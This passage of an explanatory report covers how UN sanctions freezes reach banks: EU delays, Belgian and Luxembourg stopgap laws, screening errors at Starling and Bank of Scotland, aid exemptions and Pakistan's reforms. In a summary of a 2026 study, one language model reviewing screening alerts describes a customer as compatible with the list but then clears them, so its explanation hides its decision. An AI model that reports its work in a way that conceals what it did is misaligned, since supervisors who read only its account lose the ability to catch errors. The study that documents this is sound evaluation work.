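Poland's defence concerned Iran. The EU had listed the Iranian people and organisations in question before the UN did, so its delay in copying the UN's decision made no difference. American banks were in a similar position when the UN listed Nabagala. The defence works only if the EU acts before the UN, and a government cannot count on that for the next listing.

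### Stopgap laws in Belgium and Luxembourg

Belgium has tried two ways of covering the gap by law. The finance ministry (FPS Finance) describes both on its page *International financial sanctions (United Nations)*.

Under the older system, the finance minister issued a decree after each UN listing. The decree retroactively froze the person's assets in Belgium, from the date of the UN's decision until an amended EU regulation took over. Suppose the UN listed a customer on Monday, the customer asked to withdraw money on Tuesday, and the decree appeared on Thursday. On Tuesday the bank could guess that a decree would follow, but it could not be certain. If it paid, the decree would later cover the day of the payment. If it refused, it had no published Belgian text to show the customer.

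The system also created a lot of administrative work because officials had to prepare a decree for every name. FPS Finance adds that the FATF still did not consider the system efficient enough to meet the duty to freeze immediately.

A law of 2 May 2019 abolished the decrees. Article 236 of the law applies UN asset freezes in Belgium from the date the Security Council passes them, and Article 237 provides penalties for firms that do not comply. When the UN adds a name, the Belgian duty now begins without any action by the minister. The Commission amends the EU annex later, and the bank then has a duty under EU law as well. On the Tuesday in the example above, a law already in force would require the bank to refuse the withdrawal.

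Luxembourg has had a similar rule since its law of 19 December 2020. Article 4(2) automatically makes UN designations part of national law by reference to the UN's list, according to the Luxembourg Ministry of Finance's *Restrictive measures in financial matters*. The ministry's page links to a press release for each new name. It dates the entry for Abubakar Swalleh to 16 June 2025, the day the UN listed him. The page also includes two Haitian gangs, Gran Grif and Viv Ansanm, under 8 July 2025, so the law is not limited to the UN's terrorism lists.

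In both countries a bank has to check the UN's list directly, as banks do in Mauritius. If it screens only against names in force under EU law, it will miss new UN names during the days before they take effect in EU law, which is the gap the national law exists to cover.

The Belgian and Luxembourg laws can remove the delay when a person is added to the UN list, but they cannot speed up a removal. When the UN takes a person off the list, the national freeze may end at once, but the EU regulation still lists that person and national law cannot override it. The bank must keep the account frozen until the Commission has amended the annex again.

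### Why Belgium's grade did not improve

Belgium received the same grade on Recommendation 6 before and after it changed its system. The FATF's *Belgium's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2015) rated it partially compliant when it still relied on decrees. An FATF statement that April mentioned weaknesses in how Belgium applied targeted financial sanctions. The FATF's *Belgium's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025) again rated it partially compliant. The assessors had visited in January and February 2025, more than five years after the new law.

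It would be easy to put both grades down to the EU's delay, but the second probably has another cause. The FATF's published summary gives no reason for it. A better clue is Belgium's grade on Recommendation 7, which also requires countries to apply UN asset freezes without delay:

| | 2015 | 2018 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation 6 (terrorism) | Partially compliant | No new grade reported | Partially compliant |
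| Recommendation 7 (weapons of mass destruction) | Partially compliant | Partially compliant | Largely compliant |

The 2018 grade comes from the FATF's *Belgium’s progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing*, a follow-up to the first evaluation. The grade on Recommendation 7 stayed low under the decrees and rose after the 2019 law, which covers both kinds of UN freeze. If slow application of UN listings were still Belgium's main problem, it should have kept both grades low.

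The main difference between the two standards is that Recommendation 6 also covers national listings under resolution 1373. Judging by the grades, Belgium's remaining weakness may lie in these national listings, though the assessors may instead have had several smaller criticisms. The grades suggest that a country can repair the route from the Security Council to its banks and still fall short on Recommendation 6.

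The grade for practical results did not change either. In both years the FATF judged Belgium moderately effective at keeping terrorists from raising, moving and using funds. That grade also covers things such as the protection of charities, so it does not measure only how quickly assets are frozen.

After the 2025 evaluation, the FATF placed Belgium in enhanced follow-up, which means more frequent progress reports. On 10 July 2026, the Belgian cabinet approved arrangements for coordinating the response, according to the SPF Chancellerie du Premier Ministre's *Cadre de gouvernance pour la mise en œuvre coordonnée* (2026). The finance ministry has drafted an action plan that runs to 2028. The priorities in the FATF's summary mainly concern money-laundering investigations and organised crime, and none mentions UN asset freezes.

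### Article 27: records during the gap

From July 2027, Article 27 of Regulation 2024/1624 will set a common EU rule for the days between a UN listing and the EU's own. The regulation is an anti-money-laundering law that applies to banks, other financial firms and some businesses outside finance, including professional football clubs.

Article 27 requires a firm to record three things about a customer whom the UN has listed: the funds and other assets it held for the customer when the UN published the listing, any transactions the customer attempted, and any transactions the firm carried out for the customer. The same duty applies to a company if listed people control it or together own more than half of it. The duty lasts from when the UN publishes the listing until the EU's own freeze applies.

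Article 27 does not require the firm to block anything, and the third kind of record implies that some transactions will go through. The law's preamble (European Union, 2024) gives the customer's basic needs as an example of what these transactions might pay for, but the article does not limit their size or purpose.

This invented example uses the nine-day gap from Nabagala's case. On Monday 6 September 2027, the UN lists a man who has €40,000 in a bank. The table compares a bank in an EU country that has no stopgap law with a bank in Belgium. Both banks notice the listing on the first day.

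| Date | What happens | Bank with Article 27 only | Bank in Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 September | The UN lists the customer | Records a balance of €40,000 | Freezes €40,000 |
| Tuesday 7 September | He orders a transfer of €25,000 to an account abroad | Makes the transfer and records it | Refuses |
| Thursday 9 September | He orders another transfer, of €20,000 | Cannot make it, since only €15,000 is left, and records the attempt | Refuses |
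| Friday 10 September | He asks for €14,000 in cash | Pays and records it | Refuses |
| Wednesday 15 September | The EU adds him to its annex | Freezes the remaining €1,000 | Keeps €40,000 frozen, now under EU law too |

The first bank has obeyed Article 27 throughout, but the freeze applies to only one fortieth of the money. The bank's records are still useful because they show where the €25,000 went, so the authorities can ask the other country to freeze it. If the transfer went to an account in the man's own name in London, British law would already have frozen that account. For the €14,000 in cash, the records show only when it left the bank.

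Other rules might stop some of these payments. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the national financial intelligence unit, and a UN listing for ties to ISIL or Al-Qaida is an obvious ground for suspicion. A cautious bank would probably report the transfer on Tuesday before making it, and the authorities might then be able to hold it. But this depends on a judgment about each payment, whereas a freeze blocks all of them.

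Article 27 also leaves some doubt about when a bank must search its files. Under Article 26(4), banks must check their customers after every new designation "in relation to targeted financial sanctions". Pavlidis explains that the regulation defines this term by reference to decisions of the Council of the EU. Read strictly, the explicit duty to search therefore begins when the EU acts, not when the UN does. Yet a bank cannot record a customer's balance at the time of the UN's announcement unless it knows that the customer is on the UN's list. In practice, Article 27 therefore requires an earlier search against that list, though it does not mention one. A bank that searches late will have to reconstruct the balance from its account history.

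The wording of Article 27 does not prevent a country from requiring a full freeze during the same period. The Belgian and Luxembourg laws can therefore remain in force alongside it, and banks in those countries will have to keep the records as well as freeze the funds.

### Whether the EU step is worth the delay

Supporters of the EU step can point out that one amendment to one annex binds every bank in 27 countries from the same date and on the same terms. The regulation also lets national authorities release frozen money for basic expenses and protects banks that freeze in good faith. Separately, the EU publishes guidance on what to do when a customer shares a listed person's name. A country that relies on its own law during the gap has to settle these matters itself, and EU guidance may not be enough. In 2018 assessors criticised Latvia for relying on that guidance for the procedures by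 which people can seek removal from the UN's lists, because it was not binding and did not tell holders of frozen assets what procedure to follow.

The other main argument concerns rights. According to the preamble to EU Regulation 2024/1624, the EU must check that each listing respects fundamental rights before giving it effect. The resulting regulation is an EU act, so the person named in it can ask the EU's courts to annul it, as the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi successfully did. No court can annul the UN committee's decision. If the EU copied the UN's list automatically, it would give up its chance to examine a name before the freeze began.

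That examination may not achieve much in a few days. The state that proposed the name may have kept its evidence confidential, and the Commission has no seat on the UN committee. In most cases the Commission can probably do little more than read the committee's stated reasons and check that they make sense. The courts can examine a case far more closely, but only after the freeze has begun. A listed person would still have the right to court review if a temporary freeze started on the first day and the EU's regulation followed later.

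Waiting for the EU's act also risks more harm than freezing the money at once. If a listing is mistaken, a temporary freeze adds about nine days to one that may last for years, and the person can recover the money when it ends. Those days can still do harm, for instance if a business cannot pay its staff, so a temporary freeze would need exemptions from the start. But if the listing is sound and the customer empties the account before the EU acts, the authorities may never recover the money. The Belgian arrangement therefore seems better, because a national freeze covers the gap until the EU's act brings common rules and access to the EU's courts.

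National laws can do this only one country at a time. A listed person with accounts in Brussels and in an EU country without a stopgap loses access to the Brussels account on the day of the UN's decision but can keep using the other. The EU could have removed this difference by writing a temporary freeze into Article 27, but it chose a duty to keep records instead. How much of a customer's money is left when the EU acts will therefore still depend on which EU country the account is in.

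## Starling Bank and the two errors of screening

Once a listing has legal force, the freeze depends on whether the bank's screening identifies the right customer. A bank can miss a listed person and keep serving them, or it can refuse a lawful customer or payment. Compliance specialists call the second error over-compliance when the bank refuses in order to avoid any risk of a breach. Stricter checks usually reduce the number of missed names but increase the number of wrong refusals.

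### From the list to a frozen account

After loading the list, the software normalises the names on it and in the bank's records so that trivial differences do not affect the comparison. It converts capitals to lower case, strips accents and hyphens, and may drop titles or the Arabic article "al". It then scores how similar each listed name is to each name in the bank's records. If a score reaches the bank's chosen threshold, the software raises an alert, which is a possible match for a person to review.

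Many banks split the review into two levels. A level-1 analyst follows a written policy to compare the customer's date of birth and other details with those on the list, and closes the alert if the customer is clearly someone else. Any doubtful alert goes to a level-2 investigator, who can ask the customer for documents. When the match is real, the bank blocks the account and reports the match. In Britain the report goes to the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), part of the Treasury, and firms must often send it "as soon as practicable", according to OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026).

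Banks should screen customers when they apply for an account and again whenever the list changes. They also screen payments, since the person at the other end may be on the list even if the customer is not.

The comparison of names is harder than it sounds, because Arabic and Russian names have no single spelling in Latin letters. Take this invented entry in the UN's format:

> QDi.999 Name: 1: TARIQ 2: JAMIL 3: AL-NUHASI 4: na
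> DOB: 14 Mar. 1979 POB: na Good quality a.k.a.: na Low quality a.k.a.: Abu Salim Nationality: na Passport no: na Address: na

Edit distance is a simple way to compare two names. It is the smallest number of single letters that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn one name into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer name, including spaces, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score. After normalisation, the listed name is "tariq jamil nuhasi", which has 18 characters. The first three customers below are the listed man with papers from different countries. The fourth is an unrelated man whose name includes Kamil, which is a different name from Jamil.

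| Name in the bank's records | After normalisation | Changes | Edit distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarık Cemil Nuhasi (Turkish spelling) | tarik cemil nuhasi | q to k, j to c, a to e | 3 | 83.3% |
| Tarek Gamil El-Nohasi (Egyptian spelling) | tarek gamil nohasi | i to e, q to k, j to g, u to o | 4 | 77.8% |
| Tarek Djamil Ennouhassi (French spelling) | tarek djamil ennouhassi | i to e, q to k; add d, e, n, o, s | 7 | 69.6% |
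| Tariq Kamil al-Nuhasi (a different man) | tariq kamil nuhasi | j to k | 1 | 94.4% |

With a threshold of 85%, the software raises an alert on the innocent man and on none of the three true matches. To catch all three, the bank would have to lower the threshold below 70%, which would also raise alerts on a great many unrelated people.

Commercial products use better measures than this. They can compare the parts of a name in any order, match names that sound alike and recognise common transliterations. The UN committee also helps by adding spellings as aliases. The software can then compare a customer's name with each alias and use the best score. The entry for Ayman al-Zawahiri, then the leader of Al-Qaida, had 13 good-quality aliases in a copy of the list that the Hong Kong government gazetted in 2019. One was "Eddaouahiri Ayman", a French-style spelling much like the third in the table.

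The grading of aliases can mislead, though. In a 2019 press release, the United Nations gave "Saif Al-'Adil" and "Seif al Adel" as low-quality aliases of the Al-Qaida leader Sayf al-Adl, although both are ordinary spellings of his name. A bank that ignores low-quality aliases to reduce its alerts would not screen for either spelling.

### Why almost every alert is false

Hardly any bank customers are on a sanctions list, so even accurate software produces mostly false alerts. Suppose a bank has a million customers and two of them are listed. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the problem:

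| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Listed customers found | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Other customers wrongly flagged | 1%, or about 10,000 | 0.1%, or about 1,000 |
| Total alerts | About 10,002 | About 1,001 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 1 in about 5,000 | 1 in about 1,000 |

The general formula is

share of true alerts = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of customers who are listed, r is the share of listed customers the software finds and f is the share of other customers it wrongly flags. With the low threshold, p is 0.000002, r is 1 and f is 0.01, so the share of true alerts is about 0.02%. Because p is so small, f has to be tiny before true alerts make up even a tenth of the total. In the example the bank could wrongly flag only 18 of its million customers.

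The high threshold saves nine-tenths of the work but lets one of the two listed customers through. Reviewing alerts takes a lot of work. When the British bank Starling checked its 3.5 million customers in February 2023, its software raised about 48,000 alerts, or one for every 73 customers, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how British financial firms behave. At five minutes each, those alerts would take one person more than two years to review. Checking payments can produce alerts even more often. A later check of 3,988,143 of Starling's past payments produced 795,712 alerts, about one for every five.

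An analyst who has closed thousands of false alerts has good reason to expect the next one to be false, so a real match can reach a human reviewer and still be missed.

### Starling checked 39 names out of 3,088

Starling has no branches and serves its customers through a phone app. It grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. For most of that time, its software compared them with only 39 of the 3,088 individuals (1.3%) on the British financial sanctions list, which includes the UN's names.

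The cause was a wrong setting, in place since 20 July 2017, which limited the comparison to listed people with British citizenship or residence. A man on the 1267 list with an address in Iraq could have applied for an account under the exact name the UN had published without triggering an alert. Better name matching would not have helped, because the software would not have compared his name with the entry on the list.

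Starling found the fault five and a half years later, when its compliance staff reviewed the whole screening system. On 30 January 2023 they noticed that the software had produced no sanctions alerts on individual customers since 1 July 2022. A bank with millions of customers should get false alerts all the time, so even a week without any would have been suspicious. But Starling kept no figures on the number of alerts, and it had no record of testing the software. Staff could have exposed the fault in 2017 by entering a fictitious customer with a listed person's name.

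The bank and the regulator both had an earlier chance to fix this. In March 2021 the FCA wrote to Starling that the bank was in practice screening customers only against listed people known to live in Britain or have links to it. This contradicted Starling's own policy, which promised checks against the British, EU, UN and American lists. The FCA added that Starling had accepted the risk of opening an account for a listed person who had moved to Britain without the authorities' knowledge, and had given little reason for doing so. In the 2024 notice the FCA calls the fault a misconfiguration, but the bank had evidently known about at least part of it and tolerated it, and the setting stayed the same for almost two years after the FCA wrote.

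The review also found that Starling rescreened its customers only every 14 days, a schedule it had kept from when it was much smaller. A customer whom the UN listed the day after a check could have used the account for almost two weeks, whereas a bank in Mauritius has 24 hours to search its files. Starling screened new customers only after opening their accounts. For payments, it used a tool designed for customer names, and it did not screen some international transfers.

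Starling corrected the setting on 10 February 2023 and later began daily screening. It found that at least one listed person had opened an account. It also checked past payments, which took until September 2024, and reported a number of possible breaches to the authorities.

The FCA fined the bank £28,959,426 that month. It started from 15% of Starling's revenue over four years, or about £168 million, and reduced this to £40 million because it considered the larger sum disproportionate. Starling then received a 30% discount for settling early, which brought the fine to £28 million. The remaining £959,426 is Starling's income from customers it should not have accepted, plus interest.

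Those customers relate to a separate breach. In 2021 Starling agreed not to open accounts for high-risk customers while it improved its controls, but it then opened 54,359 such accounts. The FCA did not divide the fine between the two breaches, so nobody can tell how much was for the screening fault. The fine was also not for any particular payment to a listed person. OFSI enforces the sanctions themselves, while the FCA checks whether banks have adequate systems. Starling Bank (2024) accepted the findings in full and apologised.

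### A missed spelling at Bank of Scotland

Bank of Scotland's software did have the customer's name on its list, but did not match it to another spelling. On 6 February 2023 a man under British sanctions against Russia opened an account at Halifax, one of the bank's brands, with a British passport he had received the month before. Financial Reporter's *Bank of Scotland fined £160,000 for breaching UK's Russia sanctions* identifies him as Ovsyannikov, whom President Putin had appointed governor of Sevastopol after Russia annexed Crimea.

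According to OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), the name in the passport differed from the one on the British list by one changed letter and one extra letter in the forename, a missing middle name, and one changed letter in the surname. The changed letters are common alternatives in transliteration from Russian. A simple edit distance would count the letter differences as only three changes, and the missing middle name would probably count for more than all three together.

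The software raised no sanctions alert, but a separate check flagged him the day after he opened the account. Banks also screen for politically exposed persons, people such as ministers and governors whose positions make corruption more likely. Lloyds Banking Group, the bank's parent company, used a commercial list for this screening, and that list included the spelling in his passport.

A member of staff began to review the alert on 20 February and found from news reports that he was under sanctions. But the reviewer wrongly concluded that Britain, as well as the EU, had taken him off its list. The review procedure did not expressly require staff to pass every possible sanctions link to the sanctions team. The account stayed open for four more days, during which £75,000 came in. The bank identified him on 24 February only because it was investigating a related account.

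Bank of Scotland had processed 24 payments worth £77,383.39 in total. OFSI set the penalty at £320,000 and halved it because Lloyds had reported the breach promptly and voluntarily. *UK Financial Sanctions Compliance and Enforcement Update* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, dates the £160,000 penalty to 26 January 2026, but OFSI dates it to 10 November 2025 in the notice. The January date is probably when OFSI made the penalty public.

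A change in British law before these payments had allowed OFSI to fine a bank without proving that it knew or suspected anything. OFSI still considered the bank's knowledge when setting the size of the penalty, and counted it against the bank that it had the information it needed from 20 February. It also criticised Lloyds for not using a commercial list, or its own data, to add spellings to its sanctions screening. No rule requires firms to buy such a list, but OFSI expects those with greater exposure to sanctions to improve the official list in some way. The government's own file is therefore only a minimum, and a bank that loads every name correctly and on time can still face a penalty over a spelling the government did not publish.

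### Two tests of better matching

Two studies from 2026 tested whether language models can do better than the usual software. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) used decisions by analysts at the data company OpenSanctions, who since 2021 have compared records from different lists and judged whether they describe the same person, company or ship. It covers 755,540 such pairs from 293 sources.

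The researchers gave samples of these pairs to OpenSanctions' own rule-based matcher and to several language models. They measured precision, the share of claimed matches that are real, and recall, the share of real matches found:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matcher | 84.5% | 99.4% |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which a bank can run itself | 98.6% | 97.9% |
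| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.1% | 92.1% |

The rule-based matcher missed almost nothing, but it accepted far too many false matches. It gave a match score of 0.98 out of 1 to two men named Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of banned persons, although they have different identity numbers and fathers. The language models rejected many more false matches, but they had trouble with names in different scripts and sometimes treated a one-day difference in dates as proof that two records described different people.

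Smith and colleagues conclude that accuracy on single pairs is close to its practical limit. That may be true of their data, but about 77% of the pairs in the study were real matches, a far higher share than among a bank's alerts. A third of all pairs were also secondary records that the system had merged automatically, which made every method look better. GPT-4o wrongly accepted about 4% of the pairs that did not match, and the rule-based matcher about 62%. At those rates, in the invented bank above, with 10,000 false alerts and two true ones, GPT-4o would accept about 390 false alerts and the rule-based matcher about 6,200. Only about one in 200 of GPT-4o's accepted matches would be real, compared with almost 99% in the study. The bank's false alerts might be easier to reject, because OpenSanctions had already filtered the easy cases out of the study's data, but GPT-4o's gain over the rule-based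 matcher is large either way.

The second study, *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026), is closer to a bank's daily work. It tested whether language models could replace the level-1 analyst. Turkish banks, including the one where Huyut works, must keep their main systems in the country, so the study used open-weight models, which a bank can download and run on computers of its choice. Huyut preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and tests before running the models on the data.

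Huyut took 7,103 entries for people on the British and EU lists and invented 12,200 customers. Of these customers, 1,200 were listed people, some under their exact names and others under aliases or names with typing errors, a different word order or Turkish spellings. The other 11,000 were innocent, including some whose names were the same as or similar to a listed person's. Ordinary matching software with a threshold of 85 then raised alerts.

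This first step missed the most listed people. The software found every listed person whose name matched exactly, but only 69% of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic names, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. It missed 83 listed people, 62 of them in this group. A second method, which compares numerical representations of names and can use the original script, found 74% of the group. No analyst or model can correct these misses, because there is no alert to review. The weakness matters especially for UN sanctions because many people on the 1267 list have Arabic names.

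Three models then reviewed the alerts under a written bank policy. They could clear a customer only if the date of birth clearly conflicted with the list or the name was clearly a different one. Huyut compared them with a simple rule that cleared a customer only if the dates conflicted:

| Method | Listed people wrongly cleared, original data | Listed people wrongly cleared, corrected data | Innocent customers sent to level 2, per 1,000 screened |
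|---|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 1.8% | 0% | 24.4 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 1.9% | 1.9% | 16.9 |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 2.2% | 2.2% | 7.0 |
| gemma-4-31b | 1.5% | 1.6% | 0.6 |

Correcting the data reverses the main safety result. To pass the preregistered test, a model could clear at most two percentage points more listed people than the rule did, allowing for chance. All three models passed on the original data. But the rule should not have cleared anyone on the list, so Huyut traced its errors and found a mistake in the program that had generated the fictional customers.

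That program was supposed to give some listed people small errors in their dates of birth, which reviewers had to overlook under the policy. For 21 people, it produced dates that truly conflicted with the list, so the policy required clearing them. The test counted it as a failure when the rule cleared them and as a success when the models sent them on. Without those 21 people, the rule makes no errors and none of the models passes the test.

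The DeepSeek model treated small date errors as conflicts, which the policy prohibited. Gemma mostly treated typing errors and changes of word order as different names. Qwen often described the name and date as compatible but then cleared the customer, so a supervisor who read only its explanation would have found nothing wrong.

Huyut suggests using a fixed rule to compare the dates and a model to judge only the names, though the study did not test this combination. It seems sensible, since the models' advantage came from recognising different names. Huyut also recommends that people check a sample of the alerts that a model clears. A listed person who gets through will be among those alerts, though banks may be tempted to check the ones the model sends on instead.

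Neither study measured how well human analysts perform under the same conditions, so a miss rate of 2% might be better or worse than a bank's current rate. At Bank of Scotland, the software and a person both failed with the same customer.

### Aid payments to Afghanistan

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, several members of their new government were already on the UN's Taliban list. Aid organisations had to pay taxes, permit fees and electricity bills to that government's ministries and public companies. A compliance officer at a London bank could hardly be sure whether a fee paid to a listed minister's department counted as making funds available to the minister.

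An aid transfer to Kabul might also pass through the organisation's own bank, a second bank that handled the dollars and a bank in Afghanistan. Each had its own software and lawyers, and any of them could stop the payment by refusing it. The FATF called for aid to arrive "without delay, disruption or discouragement", according to AMLP Forum's *FATF public statement on the situation in Afghanistan*. The FATF also used "without delay" as its standard for freezing money, but at the time Recommendation 6 contained no exemption for aid.

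The Security Council dealt with the legal problem in three steps. The first, Resolution 2615 of December 2021, declared that humanitarian aid and other activities that support basic human needs in Afghanistan do not violate the Taliban sanctions. It expressly covered the processing of payments, so a bank did not need a permit for each transfer.

Resolution 2664 of December 2022 extended the idea to all UN asset freezes. It covers UN agencies, aid organisations that take part in UN-coordinated relief plans, and their staff and local partners. A small charity that works outside those plans may not qualify. The exemption was to last only two years for the 1267 list, but Resolution 2761 of December 2024 removed that limit.

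These exemptions allow a bank to make a payment but do not oblige it to. In *Recommendations to address derisking of humanitarian transfers for regulators*, the Norwegian Refugee Council (NRC), an aid organisation, lists several reasons why transfers remain difficult. (Banks "de-risk" when they end business with a whole group of customers to avoid the risks some of them pose.) Some exemptions are long and unclear or have time limits. Many officials, bankers and aid workers do not know about them. National counter-terrorism laws may lack a matching exemption, so a payment that the UN permits could still expose the bank to prosecution at home. NRC also blames supervisors who tolerate no risk, although the FATF asks for checks in proportion to the risk.

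In June 2026 the FATF revised Recommendation 6 of its standards so that sanctions do not block the money and goods needed for humanitarian aid and basic human needs. According to FATF (2026), the new text incorporates the exemption in resolutions 2664 and 2761. The Statesman's *FATF revises terror-funding sanctions rules, brings humanitarian exemptions into focus* reports that countries must also comply with resolution 2615, which covers Afghanistan.

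NRC had asked for this in its *Recommendations to address derisking of humanitarian transfers for FATF*, along with a similar safeguard in Recommendation 5, which covers the crime of financing terrorism. The FATF's June announcement mentions only Recommendation 6, so fear of prosecution may persist after the change.

The revision gives governments a reason to add humanitarian exemptions to their sanctions laws, because assessors can now lower a country's grade if it has none. The revision's effect on banks will depend on national supervisors. In *International cooperation*, Finland's supervisor, Finanssivalvonta, tells firms not to cut off entire classes of customers and to make sure that aid money, funds for charities' lawful work and migrants' remittances can flow.

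### Why a bank would rather refuse

A bank that misses a match can be fined and named in a public notice, while a bank that wrongly refuses a payment usually loses only a fee. The customer may complain or go elsewhere, but regulators rarely publish anything about lawful payments that banks refuse, so over-compliance is much harder to measure than missed matches.

Suppose a charity wants to send £50,000 to buy food in Afghanistan. The figures below are invented, except that the fine is the size of Bank of Scotland's:

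| | No humanitarian exemption | With an exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Fee the bank earns | £30 | £30 |
| Staff time to review the payment | −£25 | −£25 |
| Staff time to check that the exemption applies | None | −£10 |
| Expected fine, at a 1 in 10,000 chance of £160,000 | −£16 | About £0 |
| Result if the bank makes the payment | −£11 | −£5 |
| Result if it refuses at once | £0 | £0 |

The exemption removes the risk of a fine, but the bank still loses money on the payment because it has to pay someone to check the conditions. The bank's figures also leave out any food that isn't delivered because it refused the payment. A short, clear exemption would help more than a long one because it would take less time to check. The charity could also offer to pay a higher fee.

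The banks reply that they are responding to the rules and to the people who enforce them. NRC makes much of this case in its brief for the FATF, written from the financial sector's perspective. It notes that the FATF's standards had no humanitarian exemptions at the time and describes a climate hostile to aid transfers. The British cases give the banks some support. OFSI can fine a bank that did not know it was dealing with a listed person, and it penalised Bank of Scotland partly for failing to supplement the official list with other spellings. A bank also cannot see who receives the money once it leaves an account in Kabul, and a bank willing to make the payment still needs the other banks in the chain to agree.

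This is a good reason for caution over a difficult payment, but a weaker reason to refuse all charities that work in Afghanistan. A bank can screen a regular customer's partners once, keep the result and spread the cost over many transfers. It has little reason to do that work while supervisors look only for missed names. Supervisors could also examine a sample of refused aid payments at each inspection and ask the bank to justify them, so that it would face consequences for wrong refusals too. The FATF's revision does not require such checks, and without them refusing is still the cheapest decision for the bank in the example.

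## Pakistan and the uneven capacity of states

Starling and Bank of Scotland operate in a country where UN listings take effect at once and regulators inspect and fine banks. Many other states lack the law, the staff or the will to do this. Pakistan shows how such gaps arise and how a state can close them. It was on the FATF's grey list from June 2018 to October 2022, and during that time assessors recorded the shortcomings in its asset freezes.

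### One order for each UN change

Pakistan's United Nations (Security Council) Act dates from 1948, half a century before the 1267 list existed. Under the Act, the foreign ministry carries out Security Council decisions by issuing a statutory regulatory order, an executive order that needs no vote in parliament. For a new listing, the order reprints the person's UN entry and sets out the asset freeze, travel ban and arms embargo. Removals and amendments also need an order.

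In 2019 guidelines, the Government of Pakistan told the ministry to sign each order on the day the UN changes its list. The ministry then sends the order, electronically and by post, to named officials in federal departments and the provinces. The order creates the legal duty to freeze assets, so the speed of every freeze depends on how soon the ministry signs.

### What the assessors found missing

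The Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering (APG), one of the FATF's regional partner bodies, published its evaluation of Pakistan in October 2019. The APG rated the country partially compliant on Recommendation 6. It also gave Pakistan the lowest grade for effectiveness on ten of eleven goals, which the FATF calls Immediate Outcomes. The ten included Outcome 10, which covers keeping terrorists from raising, moving and using funds, and Outcome 11, which covers the same for people who help spread weapons of mass destruction.

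APG's *2nd Follow-Up Report* (2021) lists the faults that the evaluation had found in Pakistan's freezes. The orders came late. They required "all concerned" to act "as appropriate" without defining who was concerned, so a jeweller or an estate agent could not tell whether the freeze applied to them. It was unclear how the ban on providing money to listed people applied when they owned or controlled something jointly with others. Pakistan also had no adequate procedure for releasing accounts that banks had frozen by mistake.

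The state's own financial businesses were another weak point. Pakistan Post offered banking and insurance, and the Central Directorate of National Savings ran government savings schemes, but neither had enforceable rules against serving listed people. Postal workers were government employees, and there was no way to punish those who broke the rules on illicit finance. A listed person turned away by a commercial bank might therefore have been able to save at the post office.

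### The action plan

Pakistan agreed its first action plan with the FATF in June 2018, before the evaluation appeared. FATF's *Improving Global AML/CFT Compliance* (2018) sets out ten tasks, three of which concern asset freezes:

- Pakistan had to show that it applied the freezes effectively to everyone on the 1267 list, to everyone it had named itself under resolution 1373 and to people acting for them. This included finding and freezing land and buildings as well as money.
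- It had to show that it punished breaches, and that federal and provincial authorities worked together on these cases.
- It had to show that facilities and services owned or controlled by listed people had lost their resources.

The last task mattered in Pakistan because some listed groups operated openly. Jamaat-ud-Dawa, which the UN lists as another name for the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, ran schools, clinics and ambulances. Banks can block such a group's accounts, but only the state can take over its schools and clinics.

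Other tasks concerned payments outside the banks, including illegal money-transfer businesses and couriers who carry cash across borders. Most of the ten tasks required Pakistan to show results, so new laws alone would not complete the plan.

Progress was slow at first. Pakistan missed deadlines in January and May 2019, and in June the FATF gave it until October to finish or face further action, according to South Asia Terrorism Portal's *FATF tells Pakistan to complete action plan by October* (2019). The FATF added a second plan in June 2021. The two plans had 34 items in total, according to Daily Times' *Off the hook* (2022), so the ten items published in 2018 were probably headings for more detailed tasks.

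### What banks had to do from 2019

On 4 March 2019 the government issued a general order under the 1948 Act on freezing and seizing assets. The guidelines explain how banks should apply it. Each bank must keep the list in electronic form, check its customers against it continually and look for assets that a listed person owns indirectly. It must freeze assets without delay, which the guidelines generally interpret as within 24 hours of receiving the foreign ministry's order. In Mauritius, the 24 hours run from the UN's publication.

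If all of a customer's details match the UN entry, the bank freezes the account at once and stops serving the customer. If only some match, the bank freezes the account temporarily and informs its regulator, which passes the details to the interior ministry. The ministry then has five working days to establish with the police and security agencies whether the customer is the listed person.

Few real matches would be complete, since UN entries often lack a passport number or an exact address, so the interior ministry would have to decide most of the cases that matter. It can ask agencies that know far more than a bank does, and the money cannot leave in the meantime. But innocent customers with similar names can lose access to their accounts for a week. Read literally, the guidelines would also require banks to refer every customer who shares a name with someone on the list to the ministry.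 The invented bank's 10,000 false alerts would overwhelm any office, so in practice banks must be closing the obvious ones themselves.

The guidelines cover much more than banks. Land registries must block sales of a listed person's property, and provincial home departments must seize it. The authorities must also deal with vehicles and with rent from the property. Financial regulators send the foreign ministry a compliance report every month.

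### What the assessors accepted

By October 2020, the cut-off date for its second follow-up report, APG was satisfied with most of this and raised Recommendation 6 to largely compliant. The foreign ministry typically issued its orders the day after a UN change, and sometimes on the same day, even at weekends and on public holidays. The delay can be shorter than a full day because Islamabad is nine or ten hours ahead of New York. When the UN announces a listing at 5 pm, it is already the next morning in Pakistan.

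The 2019 general order applied to "any person", which covers companies and public bodies as well as individuals. A July 2020 law allowed prison terms of up to ten years for breaking the orders, and fines of up to 50 million rupees (about $300,000) for companies. Another change that month protected people who freeze assets in good faith. Pakistan Post had handed its banking business to Habib Bank, a commercial bank with its own regulator.

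Some gaps remained, though APG considered them minor. Lawyers and notaries had no detailed rules. The order on the Taliban list banned "donations" to listed people, and APG thought this word might not cover a payment for goods or services, such as buying a listed man's car.

The grades for Pakistan's laws rose quickly after a slow start:

| | October 2019 | February 2020 | May 2021 | August 2022 |
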